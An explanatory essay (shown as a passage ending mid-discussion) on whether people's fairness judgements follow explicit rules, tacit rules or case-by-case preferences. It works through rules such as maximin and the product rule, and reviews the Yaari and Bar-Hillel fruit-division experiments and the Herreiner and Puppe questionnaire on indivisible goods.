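# Do people choose fair allocations by explicit rules or by preferences they cannot put into words?

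## What counts as holding a fairness rule

Distributive justice is the part of ethics and economics that deals with how to divide benefits and burdens among people. Philosophers and economists have proposed general rules for doing this. Researchers have also described division problems to ordinary people and asked which allocation (way of dividing things up) is fairest. The answers often follow a pattern, such as keeping shares close to equal or doing as much as possible for whoever ends up with least.

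Such a pattern looks like a rule, but people could produce it in three ways. They may know the rule and apply it. They may follow it without being able to state it, roughly as people follow the grammar of their first language. Or they may have no rule and judge each problem separately. Which of these is true affects what moral philosophers can conclude from such judgements and what researchers can learn by modelling human values from people's choices.

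### One choice, many rules

One example is a problem with two people, Dana and Eli, and three possible allocations. The numbers under their names are payoffs, meaning how much each person gets, here in dollars.

| Allocation | Dana | Eli | Lowest payoff | Total | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 25 |
| B | 6 | 9 | 6 | 15 | 54 |
| C | 4 | 12 | 4 | 16 | 48 |

A fairness rule is a condition that picks out some allocations as fairer than others across many cases. The simplest is the equal split, which gives everyone the same amount and here selects A. Maximin selects the allocation in which the worst-off person's payoff is highest. That is B, where Dana has 6. The largest-total rule, also called the utilitarian rule, selects C, by 16 to 15.

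Although each of these rules selects a different allocation, picking B does not show that someone holds maximin, because at least one other rule also selects B. *Lecture Notes on Fair Division* (Endriss, 2010) gives a longer list of criteria, including maximising the product of the payoffs. This rule selects B too, but it is not the same as maximin. It favours a high total, and between allocations with the same total it favours the more equal one. In Endriss's example, it ranks payoffs of 4 and 4 above payoffs of 2 and 6.

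People could also arrive at B in many other ways. One is to choose the largest total that gives everyone at least 5. Another is based on inequality aversion, a preference for allocations in which people's payoffs are closer together. This method scores each allocation by adding up the payoffs and subtracting some fraction or multiple of the gap between them. B scores highest whether half the gap is subtracted (10, 13.5 and 12) or the whole gap (10, 12 and 8).

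Suppose the same person must now choose between B and a new allocation D, which gives Dana 5 and Eli 14. Maximin still selects B. The product rule now selects D (70 against 54), and so does the largest total with a floor of 5, so choosing B rules out both. But subtracting the whole gap from the total also selects B, by 12 to 10. More questions would shrink the list further, but any finite set of answers leaves some rules that differ only on questions nobody has asked.

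Work on fair division also uses conditions that test an allocation without ranking all of them. A Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off. Moving from A to B is one, since Dana gains 1 and Eli gains 4, so anyone who insists on the equal split is turning down money for both of them. Requiring that no Pareto improvement remain is a weak condition on its own. An allocation that gives one person everything normally meets it, because any change would take something from that person.

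An allocation is envy-free if nobody would rather have another person's share than their own. If the payoffs are in dollars, only A is envy-free, because in B Dana would rather have Eli's 9. With other goods, the payoffs alone don't determine whether an allocation is envy-free. Suppose Dana's 6 is her enjoyment of a stack of novels and Eli's 9 is his enjoyment of a box of tools. If Dana has no use for the tools, she does not envy him.

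A rule can also depend on facts that are not in a table of payoffs. In *Fair Distribution*, Moulin retells an old story about a flute that must go to one of four children. The first has far fewer toys than the rest, the second worked hard at cleaning and fixing the flute, the third's father owns it, and the fourth is the one who can play. Their claims rest on compensation, reward, prior right and best use, respectively. Likewise, if Eli had done more of the work than Dana, a person who believes in rewarding work could choose B without holding any of the rules above.

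### Fitting a rule and following it

In *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory*, the philosopher W. V. Quine (1970) distinguished behaviour that fits a rule from behaviour that a rule guides. Behaviour fits a rule whenever the rule accurately describes it. A rule guides people's behaviour only if it helps cause that behaviour and, Quine added, only if they know the rule and can state it. He imagined two groups of Danish schoolboys who learn English from different systems of grammar that generate exactly the same sentences. Both systems fit the English of all the boys and of native speakers, but each guides only the boys who learned it.

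Quine questioned an intermediate idea he found in the linguist Noam Chomsky, that rules can guide native speakers who are unable to state them. He asked what evidence could show this, since two equivalent grammars allow exactly the same sentences, but he did not say it was impossible. He suggested looking beyond the sentences, for instance at which inferences a speaker accepts. The general view is that Chomsky answered him, but King argues in *Quine and Chomsky* that he did not.

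The difficulty is milder for fairness. Maximin and the product rule rank B and D differently, so further choices can distinguish them. But some procedures always give the same answer. A person comparing B with C might reason that moving from B to C multiplies Eli's payoff by 1.33 but divides Dana's by 1.5, so Dana loses proportionally more than Eli gains. With two people and positive payoffs, this reasoning always leads to the same allocation as multiplying the payoffs, so no choice can show which method a person used, though for most purposes this hardly matters.

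The distinction that matters is between explicit rules, tacit rules and case-by-case preferences. Someone with an explicit rule can state it and uses it to choose. Someone with a tacit rule makes choices that follow it but cannot state it, which is the middle case that Quine disputed. A case-by-case preference is a judgement about one allocation problem that does not come from any general rule, stated or unstated.

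Someone who judges case by case may still choose systematically, for example by picking B because it resembles a division that was well received last time. In cases close to the familiar ones, this person's choices will look just like those of someone who has a rule. Hahn and Chater, in *Similarity and rules*, treat judging by rule and judging by similarity as separate processes that differ in how the mind matches a new item with what it has stored, but they warn that the intuitive distinction has theoretical problems and that its relation to the evidence is unclear. The chapter *Rules* defends the older view in moral psychology, that internally represented rules underlie moral judgements, against a series of recent attacks.

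Four kinds of evidence bear on the question, and the table shows what we would expect to see under each possibility. These are tendencies, since people with good rules still make mistakes.

| Evidence | Explicit rule | Tacit rule | Case-by-case preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people say | They state a general condition, and it selects the option they chose | They say something vague, or nothing, or name a rule that does not fit their choices | They mention features of the problem at hand, and the reasons shift from problem to problem |
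| Whether choices are consistent | One rule fits nearly all of them | One rule fits nearly all of them | No one rule fits them well, though the same question may get the same answer twice |
| Whether the rule carries over to new cases | It predicts choices about other goods, numbers and wordings | It predicts them too, if the person sees the new problem as one of the same kind | A rule fitted to the old choices predicts the new ones poorly |
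| What happens to a choice that breaks the rule | They call it a mistake and change it, or they amend the rule | They may sense that something is off and change it, without being able to say why | They see no conflict and let it stand |

People's stated reasons can help distinguish an explicit rule from a tacit one, but they help little in distinguishing a tacit rule from no rule, because in both cases a person may be unable to state a general principle. Testing whether people choose consistently, including in new cases, can help with that second distinction but does little for the first. A study therefore needs data on both choices and reasons to distinguish all three possibilities.

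### When someone gives no reason

Researchers use the word "justification" for what a respondent says or writes to defend a choice. A respondent who picks B and leaves the justification box empty may have had no reason to give, or may have found typing on a phone a nuisance. Pew Research Center's *Why do some open-ended survey questions result in higher item nonresponse rates* looked at 92 questions that asked members of its online panel to answer in their own words. On average, about 18% of people skipped such a question, compared with 1% to 2% for questions with fixed options. Only 3% of Democrats and those leaning Democratic declined to name their choice for the party's 2020 presidential nomination, while 52% of respondents skipped a question about what else would reduce inequality between Black and White people in the United States. Of the features Pew examined, the effort a question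 required was most strongly related to whether people answered.

Geer's *What Do Open-Ended Questions Measure?* (1988) found much less skipping in American political surveys, where almost everyone responded. The few who did not seemed uninterested in the particular question, and Geer saw no sign that they were generally unable to answer open-ended questions. An empty box is therefore weak evidence that someone was unable to answer. It is somewhat better evidence that the person had no rule ready, since a rule just used should take little effort to write down, but that assumes the person cared enough to type it.

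Asking properly takes some care. Newell and Shanks, in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, give four criteria for testing whether people know what guided a decision:

- The test should be reliable, so that a wish to please the researcher, for example, does not colour the report.
- It should be relevant, asking only about information that bears on the decision.
- It should be immediate, before people forget.
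- And it should be sensitive, with the same cues in view as when they chose.

Researchers on fairness could break the relevance criterion more easily than any other. Suppose a researcher finds that maximin fits a set of choices, asks the respondents for their rule, and hears nothing like maximin. As Newell and Shanks argue, failing to report the researcher's rule does not show that people followed it unconsciously. The respondents may have used a cruder rule, such as "nobody should get less than 5, and after that take the bigger total", which they could have reported had anyone asked about it. Newell and Shanks also find little convincing evidence of unconscious influence in the research on decisions that they review. Sher and Winkielman (2014) reply that this understates the evidence, and that the way the mind is organised makes it likely that people sometimes cannot report what guides their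 decisions. So the respondents could still be following maximin without being able to say so.

A full justification can also mislead. Someone might choose B because it is in the middle of the list, then look for a reason, notice that B is best for Dana, and write that down. Psychologists call this confabulation, which means sincerely giving a reason that did not produce the choice. Both the choice and the stated reason fit maximin, even though the person did not use maximin to choose.

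### Consistency and revealed preference

One response to all this is to stop asking people for reasons and look only at what they choose, which economists have a well-developed way of doing. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed defining preferences in terms of choice, without any reference to states of mind. In the simplest version, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) sets out, one option counts as at least as good as another for a person if the person chooses it from some set that contains both. Choosing B from the three allocations thus reveals that B is at least as good as A and C, but not how A compares with C.

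Economists still disagree about what a revealed preference is. Behaviourists treat it as only a summary of a pattern of choices, while mentalists treat it as a state of mind that helps to cause the choices. Dietrich and List (2012) defend the mentalist view in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics* as the better fit with scientific practice. An explicit rule and a tacit one can produce identical choices, so a strict behaviourist would find little to investigate in the difference between them. Asking which kind people use is worthwhile only if something in the person produces the choices and it matters what that is.

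A standard consistency test in the revealed-preference approach requires that a person who chooses an option from a large set also choose it from any smaller set that contains it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a counterexample. A polite guest declines the last apple in the bowl when the only alternative is to take nothing, but takes the apple when there is also an orange. Her choices fail the test although she is equally polite both times. Sen (1993) argues more generally in *Internal Consistency of Choice* that nobody can call choices consistent or inconsistent without referring to something outside them, such as the person's aims, values or norms.

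The same thing can happen with fairness. A person might always reject the most unequal option and then choose the one with the largest total from those left. Given A, B and C, this person rejects C and chooses B, but given only A and B, they reject B and choose A. These choices fail the test even though the person has followed an explicit rule exactly.

Passing the test proves little either, because someone who always likes B best, C next and A least will pass it without following any rule. A researcher learns more by spelling out one rule and checking whether it fits a person's choices across problems different enough that rival rules would have predicted some choices incorrectly.

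### New cases and constructed preference

Many psychologists doubt that people always have a settled preference for a choice to reveal. In *The Construction of Preference* (1995), Paul Slovic summed up two decades of research as showing that people often form a preference while answering the question, instead of only revealing one they already had. Lichtenstein and Slovic's 2006 book of the same title describes people who build their preferences on the spot from whatever cues are available, sometimes to their own disadvantage.

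This view can be tested, because standard theories of rational choice require that a preference not depend on how the options are described or on the method of asking. A person who holds maximin should favour B over C whether the question says that Dana gets 6 dollars or that she gets 3 dollars less than Eli, and whether it asks the person to choose between B and C or to rate the fairness of each. If the answer changes, either the person was not following the rule or the new wording led them to see a different problem, and the second explanation is often hard to rule out.

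Constructed preferences, which people form when they face a question, overlap with case-by-case preferences, which do not come from a rule, but the two are different. Someone facing a question for the first time can construct an answer by applying an explicit rule. Someone can also have a firm, long-standing view about one particular division, such as a family inheritance, without any rule behind it.

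### Changing a choice that breaks the rule

Suppose someone says that fairness means doing the best for the worst-off person, and then prefers an allocation of 5 and 100 to one of 6 and 9. A researcher points out the conflict. If the person says "I slipped" and switches to 6 and 9, that is good evidence that an explicit rule governs their choices. But the person could also sensibly keep the choice and change the rule to put the worst-off first unless a tiny loss to them brings an enormous gain to someone else.

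Moral philosophers treat this back-and-forth as a method. Reflective equilibrium, a term John Rawls brought into political philosophy, is the state a person reaches by adjusting principles and particular judgements until they agree. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, people usually start from considered judgements, which they make when they are calm and well informed and do not stand to gain from the answer. In the narrow version, a person looks for principles that match those judgements and makes only minor corrections to the judgements themselves. In the wide version, the person also weighs rival principles and the arguments for and against each, and may end up with very different views.

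The method makes it hard to tell what rule a person held beforehand. Someone who refuses to change a choice may be improving a rule rather than ignoring it, and a researcher who records only whether the choice changed will miss this. Someone who does change it may be following a rule they first accepted a minute earlier, when the researcher put it into words for them. To tell these cases apart, a researcher needs to know what the person chose and said before anyone mentioned a principle.

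## Dividing fruit by need, taste and belief: Yaari and Bar-Hillel's questions

In *On Dividing Justly*, Yaari and Bar-Hillel (1984) tested theories of fair division by giving people small problems and asking for the just answer. Most were applicants to the Hebrew University in Jerusalem between 1978 and 1980. These applicants were mainly 18 to 23 years old, and each was given one problem at the end of the entrance examination.

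In the first problem, Q1, 12 grapefruit and 12 avocados must be divided between two men, Jones and Smith. Both value the fruit only for its "vitamin F", and the more of the vitamin they get, the better. Doctors have found that Jones's body derives 100 milligrams of it from each grapefruit and none from avocados, while Smith's derives 50 milligrams from each fruit of either kind. The men know all this, and they cannot trade afterwards. The applicants saw five possible divisions, with the amount of the vitamin each man would get printed beside them.

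| Jones gets | Smith gets | Jones's vitamin (mg) | Smith's vitamin (mg) | Chose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 grapefruit, 6 avocados | 6 grapefruit, 6 avocados | 600 | 600 | 8% |
| 6 grapefruit | 6 grapefruit, 12 avocados | 600 | 900 | 0% |
| 8 grapefruit | 4 grapefruit, 12 avocados | 800 | 800 | 82% |
| 9 grapefruit | 3 grapefruit, 12 avocados | 900 | 750 | 8% |
| 12 grapefruit | 12 avocados | 1,200 | 600 | 2% |

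Of the 163 people who answered, 82% gave Jones 8 grapefruit and Smith everything else. This division gives each man 800 milligrams of the vitamin. Splitting each kind of fruit evenly also gives them equal amounts, but only 600 milligrams each, because Jones gets six avocados that are useless to him instead of two more grapefruit. A rule that only requires equal amounts would therefore allow either division, while the rule "give both the highest equal amount" selects the popular one.

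Maximin explains the choice just as well, since in every other division somebody gets less than 800. The two rules agree in all the fruit problems, so the answers cannot show which of them people had in mind. They would disagree about Dana and Eli, where the highest equal amount is the 5 and 5 of allocation A and maximin selects the 6 and 9 of B. (Subtracting the whole gap from the total, the other method that selected B over D, is no real rival to maximin. With two people it always leaves twice the lower payoff, so it ranks allocations exactly as maximin does.)

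In Q1, the rules that maximize the total or the product both select the last row, which only 2% of people chose. Envy-freeness doesn't rule out any of the five divisions, because neither man would prefer the other's share in any of them.

A rule from bargaining theory, which Yaari and Bar-Hillel credit to Raiffa, Kalai and Smorodinsky, also selects the popular division. It gives each person the same fraction of the most he could get. Either man would get 1,200 milligrams from the whole shipment, so 800 is two thirds of the maximum for both. Yaari and Bar-Hillel needed another question to separate this rule from maximin.

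### As Smith's metabolism gets worse

Q2 is the same except that Smith now derives only 20 milligrams from each fruit. The bargaining rule still gives Jones 8 grapefruit, because Jones then gets 800 milligrams and Smith 320, each two thirds of his own maximum. The highest equal amount is now 400 milligrams each, which leaves Jones with 4 grapefruit. Of 146 people, 82% again chose the highest equal amount, and only 7% chose the bargaining rule's division.

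The popular answer to Q2 is also the only one of the five that is not envy-free. Jones gets 400 milligrams from his 4 grapefruit and would get 800 from Smith's 8. Whether or not they noticed this, most people chose equal vitamins over an envy-free division.

In Q3 Smith derives only 9.1 milligrams from each fruit. If both men get the same amount, the most each can have is about 200 milligrams, with 2 grapefruit for Jones and the rest of the fruit for Smith. Only 38% of 52 people chose this division, while 27% gave each man 6 grapefruit and Smith all the avocados, which provides 600 milligrams for Jones and 164 for Smith. Another 17% split both kinds of fruit evenly, although Jones could have given Smith his avocados without losing anything. With so small a sample, the 38% could easily be off by 13 points in either direction, but the drop from 82% is far bigger than that.

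The drop probably reflects how much Jones has to give up for equality. Each grapefruit that moves from Jones to Smith takes 100 milligrams from Jones and gives Smith 50 in Q1, 20 in Q2 and 9.1 in Q3, so Jones loses 2, 5 or 11 milligrams for every one Smith gains. People seem to have accepted a loss of 5 almost as readily as a loss of 2, but many balked at 11. Yaari and Bar-Hillel expected people to abandon maximin altogether if Smith's metabolism were even worse.

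This could mean that people hold a rule with a limit, such as equal vitamins unless Jones has to give up too much. Or some people may hold maximin without exceptions while others hold a different rule that gives the same answer in Q1 and Q2. People may also have judged a division that left Jones with two grapefruit to be wrong without applying any rule.

### The same numbers as tastes and beliefs

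Yaari and Bar-Hillel then kept the numbers and changed what they stood for. In Q4 Jones loves grapefruit and will pay up to $1.00 a pound for it, but he detests avocados. Smith likes both fruits equally and will pay up to $0.50 a pound for either. The two men are in the same income-tax bracket, so the difference in what they will pay is meant to reflect taste, not wealth. Q5 lowers Smith's maximum to $0.20 a pound. In Q6 nobody knows how much vitamin the fruits contain. Jones believes that a grapefruit contains 100 milligrams and an avocado none, while Smith believes that each contains 50.

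| Question | What the numbers stand for | Smith's number | Highest equal amount | All grapefruit to Jones | Even split of both fruits | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 | Need | 50 | 82% | 2% | 8% | 163 |
| Q2 | Need | 20 | 82% | 3% | 4% | 146 |
| Q3 | Need | 9.1 | 38% | 12% | 17% | 52 |
| Q4 | Taste | 50 | 28% | 35% | 9% | 122 |
| Q5 | Taste | 20 | 6% | 47% | 12% | 102 |
| Q6 | Belief | 50 | 51% | 7% | 34% | 145 |

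Q1, Q4 and Q6 are arithmetically the same problem. A rule based only on the payoffs must give all three the same answer, but people answered them differently. When the numbers stood for tastes, the most popular division was the one with the largest total, which gives Jones all the grapefruit.

Even the 28% in Q4 probably overstates how many people wanted to make the men equally satisfied. That group gave Jones 8 grapefruit, and 28% did the same in Q5, although he would now get two and a half times as much value as Smith. Only 6% gave him 4, the number that would have made the men equally satisfied in Q5. Many of those who chose 8 in Q4 may just have wanted to give more grapefruit to the man who liked them more, without giving him all of them. Smith's weaker enthusiasm in Q5 also didn't consistently count against him. More people gave Jones all the grapefruit than in Q4, but the share who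 gave him at least 8 fell from 87% to 75%.

The design may have exaggerated the contrast. Yaari and Bar-Hillel mention that the amounts of vitamin were printed beside the divisions, but they do not mention printed dollar values. If the taste questions had no such figures, people would have found it harder to see which division was equal.

Beliefs produced a different split. A third of the people who answered Q6 divided both fruits evenly. A good argument for this is that the fruits contain the same vitamins for both men, whatever each believes, so no real difference between the men justifies unequal shares. But both men would prefer a division that gives Jones 9 grapefruit and Smith all the other fruit, because each believes it would leave him better off. Enforcing the even split therefore seems to require coercion. Yaari and Bar-Hillel reply that both men may refuse this trade if each cares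 about what happens to the other. Jones believes that it would cut Smith's vitamins from 600 milligrams to 300, and Smith believes that it would cut Jones's from 600 to 450. But then each would be protecting the other from what he sees as a mistake, which raises the usual worries about paternalism.

Yaari and Bar-Hillel wrote Q7 to remove the coercion problem. Jacob has left $1,000 to his sons Reuben and Simeon, and his friend Laban must divide it. Reuben is sure the estate is worth $1,200, and Simeon is sure it is worth $800. They are not on speaking terms, so neither will learn what the other got. Laban can give each son $500, or he can give Reuben $600 and Simeon $400 so that each thinks he got half. Neither son can gain unless the other loses. Of 62 people, most with graduate training in economics, 52% chose $500 each and 48% chose $600 for Reuben and $400 for Simeon.

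### The same payoffs from different fruit

These results still fit a simple theory in which people equalise needs, mostly maximise the satisfaction of tastes, and disagree about beliefs. Q8 challenges this theory because it is also about needs and offers the same payoffs as Q1, but the fruits produce those payoffs differently.

Each grapefruit now contains 100 milligrams of vitamin F, and each avocado contains 100 milligrams of a different vitamin, G. Jones needs F, but his body uses up half a milligram of G for every milligram of F it processes. Smith needs only G. If Jones gets nothing, Smith can get 1,200 milligrams. Every 100 milligrams Jones gains requires half an avocado, so Smith loses 50. The trade-off is the same in Q1, where Smith can get 1,200 milligrams from the whole shipment, and he loses 50 and Jones gains 100 for every grapefruit he gives up. The two problems therefore have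 the same efficient pairs of payoffs.

Of the 110 people who answered Q8, only 37% chose 800 for each man. Another 38% chose 1,200 for Jones and 600 for Smith, payoffs that 2% had chosen in Q1, and 23% chose 600 for Jones and 900 for Smith, which almost nobody had chosen in Q1. The list mistakenly left out 900 for Jones and 750 for Smith, but only 8% had chosen that division in Q1, so the omission is unlikely to explain much of the change.

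Yaari and Bar-Hillel don't try to explain it, but people may have split the avocados evenly because both men need them and given the grapefruit to the only man who can use them. That gives Jones the 12 grapefruit and 6 avocados he needs to get 1,200 milligrams, and Smith the other 6 avocados, without anyone calculating totals. But the same approach to Q1 would give each man 6 grapefruit and Smith all the avocados, and hardly anyone wanted that.

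The units may matter too. In Q1, each man gets 800 milligrams of the same vitamin. In Q8, Jones gets the benefit of 800 milligrams of F and Smith gets 800 of G, and people aren't told that a milligram of each does equal good. Those who want to meet needs equally would thus have less reason to choose 800 and 800. Q8 is strong evidence against any rule that uses only the numbers, but weaker evidence against a rule about need.

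### What people said about their choices

Only a minority of the applicants used the space provided for comments in support of their answers. Yaari and Bar-Hillel give no count of these comments and quote none, and they report what they learned from them only for Q6, the question about beliefs. They conclude that people chose 8 grapefruit for Jones because it was the highest amount at which both men got equal vitamins, each by his own beliefs. They base this partly on the comments and partly on how the answers shifted when they changed one of the numbers.

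They also gave Q6 to 44 economists and graduate students in economics, who had several weeks to think about it. More than half chose the same division and gave the same explanation. This is surprising, because economists learn to distrust comparisons of different people's satisfaction, and the comparison in Q6 is especially dubious. The two men's beliefs about the fruit contradict each other, so at least one man is mistaken, and they may not really get the same amount even though each believes his total is 800.

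So at least some people could state a condition that picked out their choice, as we would expect if they had an explicit rule. But "it gives both of them the most they can equally have" might also just describe what is attractive about one division. Someone who held it as a rule would apply it to other problems too, and we cannot tell from the comments whether the people who wrote them would have done so in Q3 or Q5. People with a clear reason were probably also more likely to write one down. Most people wrote no comment, but they had just sat an entrance examination and may not have wanted to write any more.

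Yaari and Bar-Hillel acknowledge that the examination may have led applicants to treat the question as a puzzle with a correct solution, and two equal figures of 800 look like one. But they found similar patterns among people who answered in the relaxed setting of a lecture.

### One answer from each person

Each person had five minutes to answer one problem by choosing a division from a short list. Early trials suggested that this was enough time. People could also write in their own division but hardly ever did, except on one question where the researchers had listed unsuitable options by mistake and a majority wrote in their own. The more serious limitation is that nobody answered more than one problem, so the study could not test whether any individual was consistent.

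The percentages still put some limits on what individuals would have done, assuming that the groups were alike and that answering one problem would not have changed a person's answer to the next. The first assumption is plausible because Yaari and Bar-Hillel assigned the problems arbitrarily. If 82% of people choose the highest equal amount in Q1 and 28% choose it in Q4, at least 54% would choose it for needs but not for tastes. At least 64% would choose it in both Q1 and Q2, since no more than 18% depart from it in each. The limits are much wider once Q3 is added, as anywhere from 2% to 38% could choose the highest equal amount in Q1, Q2 and Q3.

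So most people do not apply this rule to every set of payoffs. The study does not show whether those who would switch between Q1 and Q4 are following a second rule, such as "equalise needs but not pleasures", or whether the two cases just strike them differently.

### Proportional to what?

Bar-Hillel and Yaari returned to the problem with simpler cases in *Judgments of Distributive Justice* (1992). Someone has to divide one or two goods between two people who differ in at most one respect, either their needs, their tastes or their beliefs. The published version (1993) starts from an idea that Aristotle stated and the sociologist George Homans later put as a formula. If P1 and P2 measure how two people stand in some respect, and R1 and R2 are their shares, the division is just when P1/P2 = R1/R2.

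Suppose there are 12 grapefruit, and Smith needs twice as many as Jones to get the same benefit. Dividing them in proportion to need gives Smith 8 and Jones 4. But if P measures how much each man benefits from one grapefruit, Jones gets 8 and Smith gets 4. Both divisions fit the formula because it doesn't specify what P measures.

According to Bar-Hillel, most people wanted shares in proportion to need, and only a minority wanted them in proportion to beliefs. When people took tastes into account at all, they gave more to the person who enjoyed the good more, but with needs they gave more to the person who got less out of it. The paper concludes that it is very hard to state anything more specific than the formula "without being ad hoc". It adds that real problems do not come with labels such as "need" or "taste", so it is hard to predict what people will find just.

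A more specific rule can easily become ad hoc. "Give both the highest equal amount, provided that they need the good and that one person loses no more than ten milligrams for each milligram the other gains" fits the majority choice in Q1 and Q2 and the shift away from equal amounts in Q3. It then needs another clause for Q8. Each clause may reflect something people care about, but if the researcher adds it after seeing the answers, it explains nothing that the answers did not already show.

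### Several rules or none

One interpretation of these results is that people hold several fairness rules and the context determines which one applies. The political philosopher Miller defends a view of this kind in *Needs-Based Justice*. He takes the fruit problems as evidence that people treat needs differently from tastes, and compares justice to a department store in which need is one important department.

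Miller does not think that a single rule governs even division by need. One candidate is to reduce total need as much as possible, but this can leave the worst-off with nothing if they are hard to help. Giving strict priority to the neediest would mean spending enormous resources on a tiny improvement for them. Weighted priority falls between the two, counting a gain for more if the recipient is needier. On one simple version, lowering someone's need from 100 to 99 counts for 100, and lowering it from 10 to 9 counts for 10. Miller finds it implausible that people consciously use such a formula, but he allows that a researcher might find weights that fit their choices. If those weights also predicted new choices, this would be a good example of a tacit rule. He rejects weighted priority as a full account, partly because enough cured headaches could outweigh one person's kidney transplant.

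Several principles could also operate at once. Miller cites a finding by the economist James Konow that people will trade off meeting needs against large gains in efficiency. On this version of the view, people share a few general principles, such as meeting needs, raising the total and rewarding effort, and the context determines how much each one counts. Q3 would then be a case in which equality would reduce the total too much. But if the weights can change with every context, they can fit any answer. Miller similarly argues that if a formula that adds up several measures of fairness needs different weights from case to case, it is not clear that it improves on a plain list of principles.

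Some evidence suggests that context affects judgments of fairness in an orderly way. *Hot Off The Press* (Bauer, 2025) summarises a series of studies in which people judged or made hypothetical divisions. They partly compensated those who could not produce enough to cover their needs, but did so less when the person was responsible for the shortfall. They also ranked kinds of need, with survival first, then decency, belonging and autonomy. In *How Context Matters*, Faravelli found that economics students were less likely than sociology students to favour equality when a problem gave minimal information, but that the difference disappeared when the same problem had a meaningful context. Context would be unlikely to bring the two groups together if it only added noise.

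The rival view is that no rules lie behind the judgements. This is close to particularism, a position in moral philosophy whose leading defender is Jonathan Dancy. He holds that moral thought and judgement "in no way depends on" a suitable supply of principles (quoted in PhilPapers' *moral particularism*). His main argument is that a reason in one case may be no reason in another, or may even count on the other side. In the fruit problems, for example, the fact that Smith gets little out of each fruit is a reason to give him more when the fruit is medicine to him, but for many people it is a reason to give him less when the fruit is a treat.

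Someone who believes in principles can reply that this description of the reason is incomplete. The reason to favour Smith is his unmet need, and that may count in his favour every time. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016), Dancy's claim about reasons allows that some considerations do in fact always count in the same direction. He claims only that they could count differently in another case.

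The encyclopedia also distinguishes principles that explain why acts are right from principles that people can use to decide what to do. A survey is much more directly relevant to the second kind. Whether people use a rule to divide the fruit does not settle whether there is a correct principle for dividing it, or whether particularism is true. More answers could test the psychological counterpart of particularism, the claim that people judge such cases without general rules.

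People can be predictable without following principles. A review of Dancy's *Ethics without Principles* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews imagines Gerry, who accepts a set of moral principles, and Patty, who reliably weighs the reasons in each case. If both behave well, both are predictable. Finding a formula that fits people's judgements doesn't show that they follow a principle either. A long enough list of situations with a verdict for each would fit anyone's judgements, but philosophers on both sides of the debate over moral principles generally agree that such a list is not a principle, because it is full of irrelevant detail and explains nothing.

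A better test would give the same person many problems. Andrejević, Feuerriegel and colleagues took a step in this direction in *Moral judgements of fairness-related actions are flexibly updated*, where 313 people judged how one person shared $10 with another, before and after learning how the recipient had treated someone else. A study of rules would need far more cases for each person. The researcher could use half of a person's cases to write a short rule, including the contexts in which it applies, and then use the rule to predict the other half. Unless the rule predicts better than assuming that the person will repeat their choice from the most similar earlier problem, there is little reason to credit the person with it.

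Problems that are hard to classify as needs or tastes would be especially useful. Yaari and Bar-Hillel mention one from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, about a sculptor whose art requires very expensive materials. If people equalise needs and maximise pleasures, those who call this a need should give the sculptor extra money to make up for the expense, and those who call it a taste should not. If they judge case by case, their label should predict much less well how they divide the money. The researcher would have to ask for the label well before asking for the division, since people who already know what they want to give the sculptor could pick the label to match.

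## Sharing goods that cannot be split: Herreiner and Puppe's questionnaire

Each applicant in the fruit study answered only one problem. In *Distributing Indivisible Goods Fairly* (2007), the economists Dorothea Herreiner and Clemens Puppe report giving each participant a series of problems about goods that cannot be split. At the end of a class in 2001, 267 students at the University of Bonn filled in the questionnaire. Of these, 158 were in their first or second year of economics, 58 were advanced economics students taking Puppe's course on theories of distributive justice, and 51 studied law.

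The questionnaire had ten problems, though the law students got only eight. Each problem involved three to six goods and two or three people, and a table showed how much each good was worth to each person. The students had to propose the division they thought fairest, in most problems as an impartial outsider. They could throw goods away, and they had room to write a short explanation under each problem.

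Problem 1 had two people and three goods.

| | Good A | Good B | Good C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 49 | 46 | 5 |
| Person 2 | 47 | 48 | 5 |

Giving A to person 1 and B to person 2 produces payoffs of 49 and 48. Giving C to person 2 as well would raise person 2's payoff to 53 without reducing person 1's. Only 23.2% of the students did this, while 70.4% threw C away. Maximin and the product rule both select 49 and 53, so most students broke both rules and turned down a Pareto improvement.

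Students threw away the spare good even more often in Problem 4, where it was worth 7, than in Problem 1, where it was worth 5, so they probably weren't discarding it because it was too trivial to bother with. Herreiner and Puppe suggest that the rate was higher in Problem 4 because a more valuable good creates more inequality. A simpler reason may be that two people tie for last place in Problem 4, while in Problem 1 person 2 is slightly behind and is the natural person to get the spare good. The instructions also told students that they could throw things away, which may have made doing so seem more normal than it would in real life.

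### How equal is equal enough?

These answers suggest the rule "make the gap between people as small as possible without wasting too much". The condition about waste is needed because hardly anyone in Problem 1 threw away all three goods, which would be perfectly equal but leave both people with nothing. Hardly anyone gave B to person 1 and A to person 2 either, although the result, 46 and 47, has the same gap as 49 and 48. Someone who explained their choice by saying "it's the most equal" would probably leave out the condition because it seems too obvious to mention, so part of an explicit rule can remain tacit.

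Even with the rider, the rule fails in other problems. For four of these problems, the table shows every division that Herreiner and Puppe list as a frequent choice.

| Problem | Payoffs | Gap between highest and lowest | Goods thrown away | Chose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49, 48 | 1 | 1 | 70.4% |
| 1 | 49, 53 | 4 | 0 | 23.2% |
| 2 | 45, 45, 45 | 0 | 0 | 26.2% |
| 2 | 47, 48, 43 | 5 | 0 | 26.2% |
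| 2 | 47, 45, 52 | 7 | 0 | 12.7% |
| 2 | 47, 93, 20 | 73 | 0 | 9.0% |
| 2 | 47, 45, 32 | 15 | 1 | 7.9% |
| 4 | 32, 33, 32 | 1 | 1 | 64.4% |
| 4 | 31, 31, 31 | 0 | 1 | 16.5% |
| 5 | 52, 48, 51 | 4 | 0 | 50.0% |
| 5 | 45, 45, 45 | 0 | 0 | 9.3% |
| 5 | 47, 46, 47 | 1 | 0 | 8.3% |
| 5 | 32, 26, 30 | 6 | 3 | 6.9% |

In Problem 4, almost four times as many students chose 32, 33 and 32 as chose exact equality at 31 each, although the unequal division gave each person only 1 or 2 more units. In Problem 5, half of them chose a division with a gap of 4 rather than 45 each or the nearly equal 47, 46 and 47.

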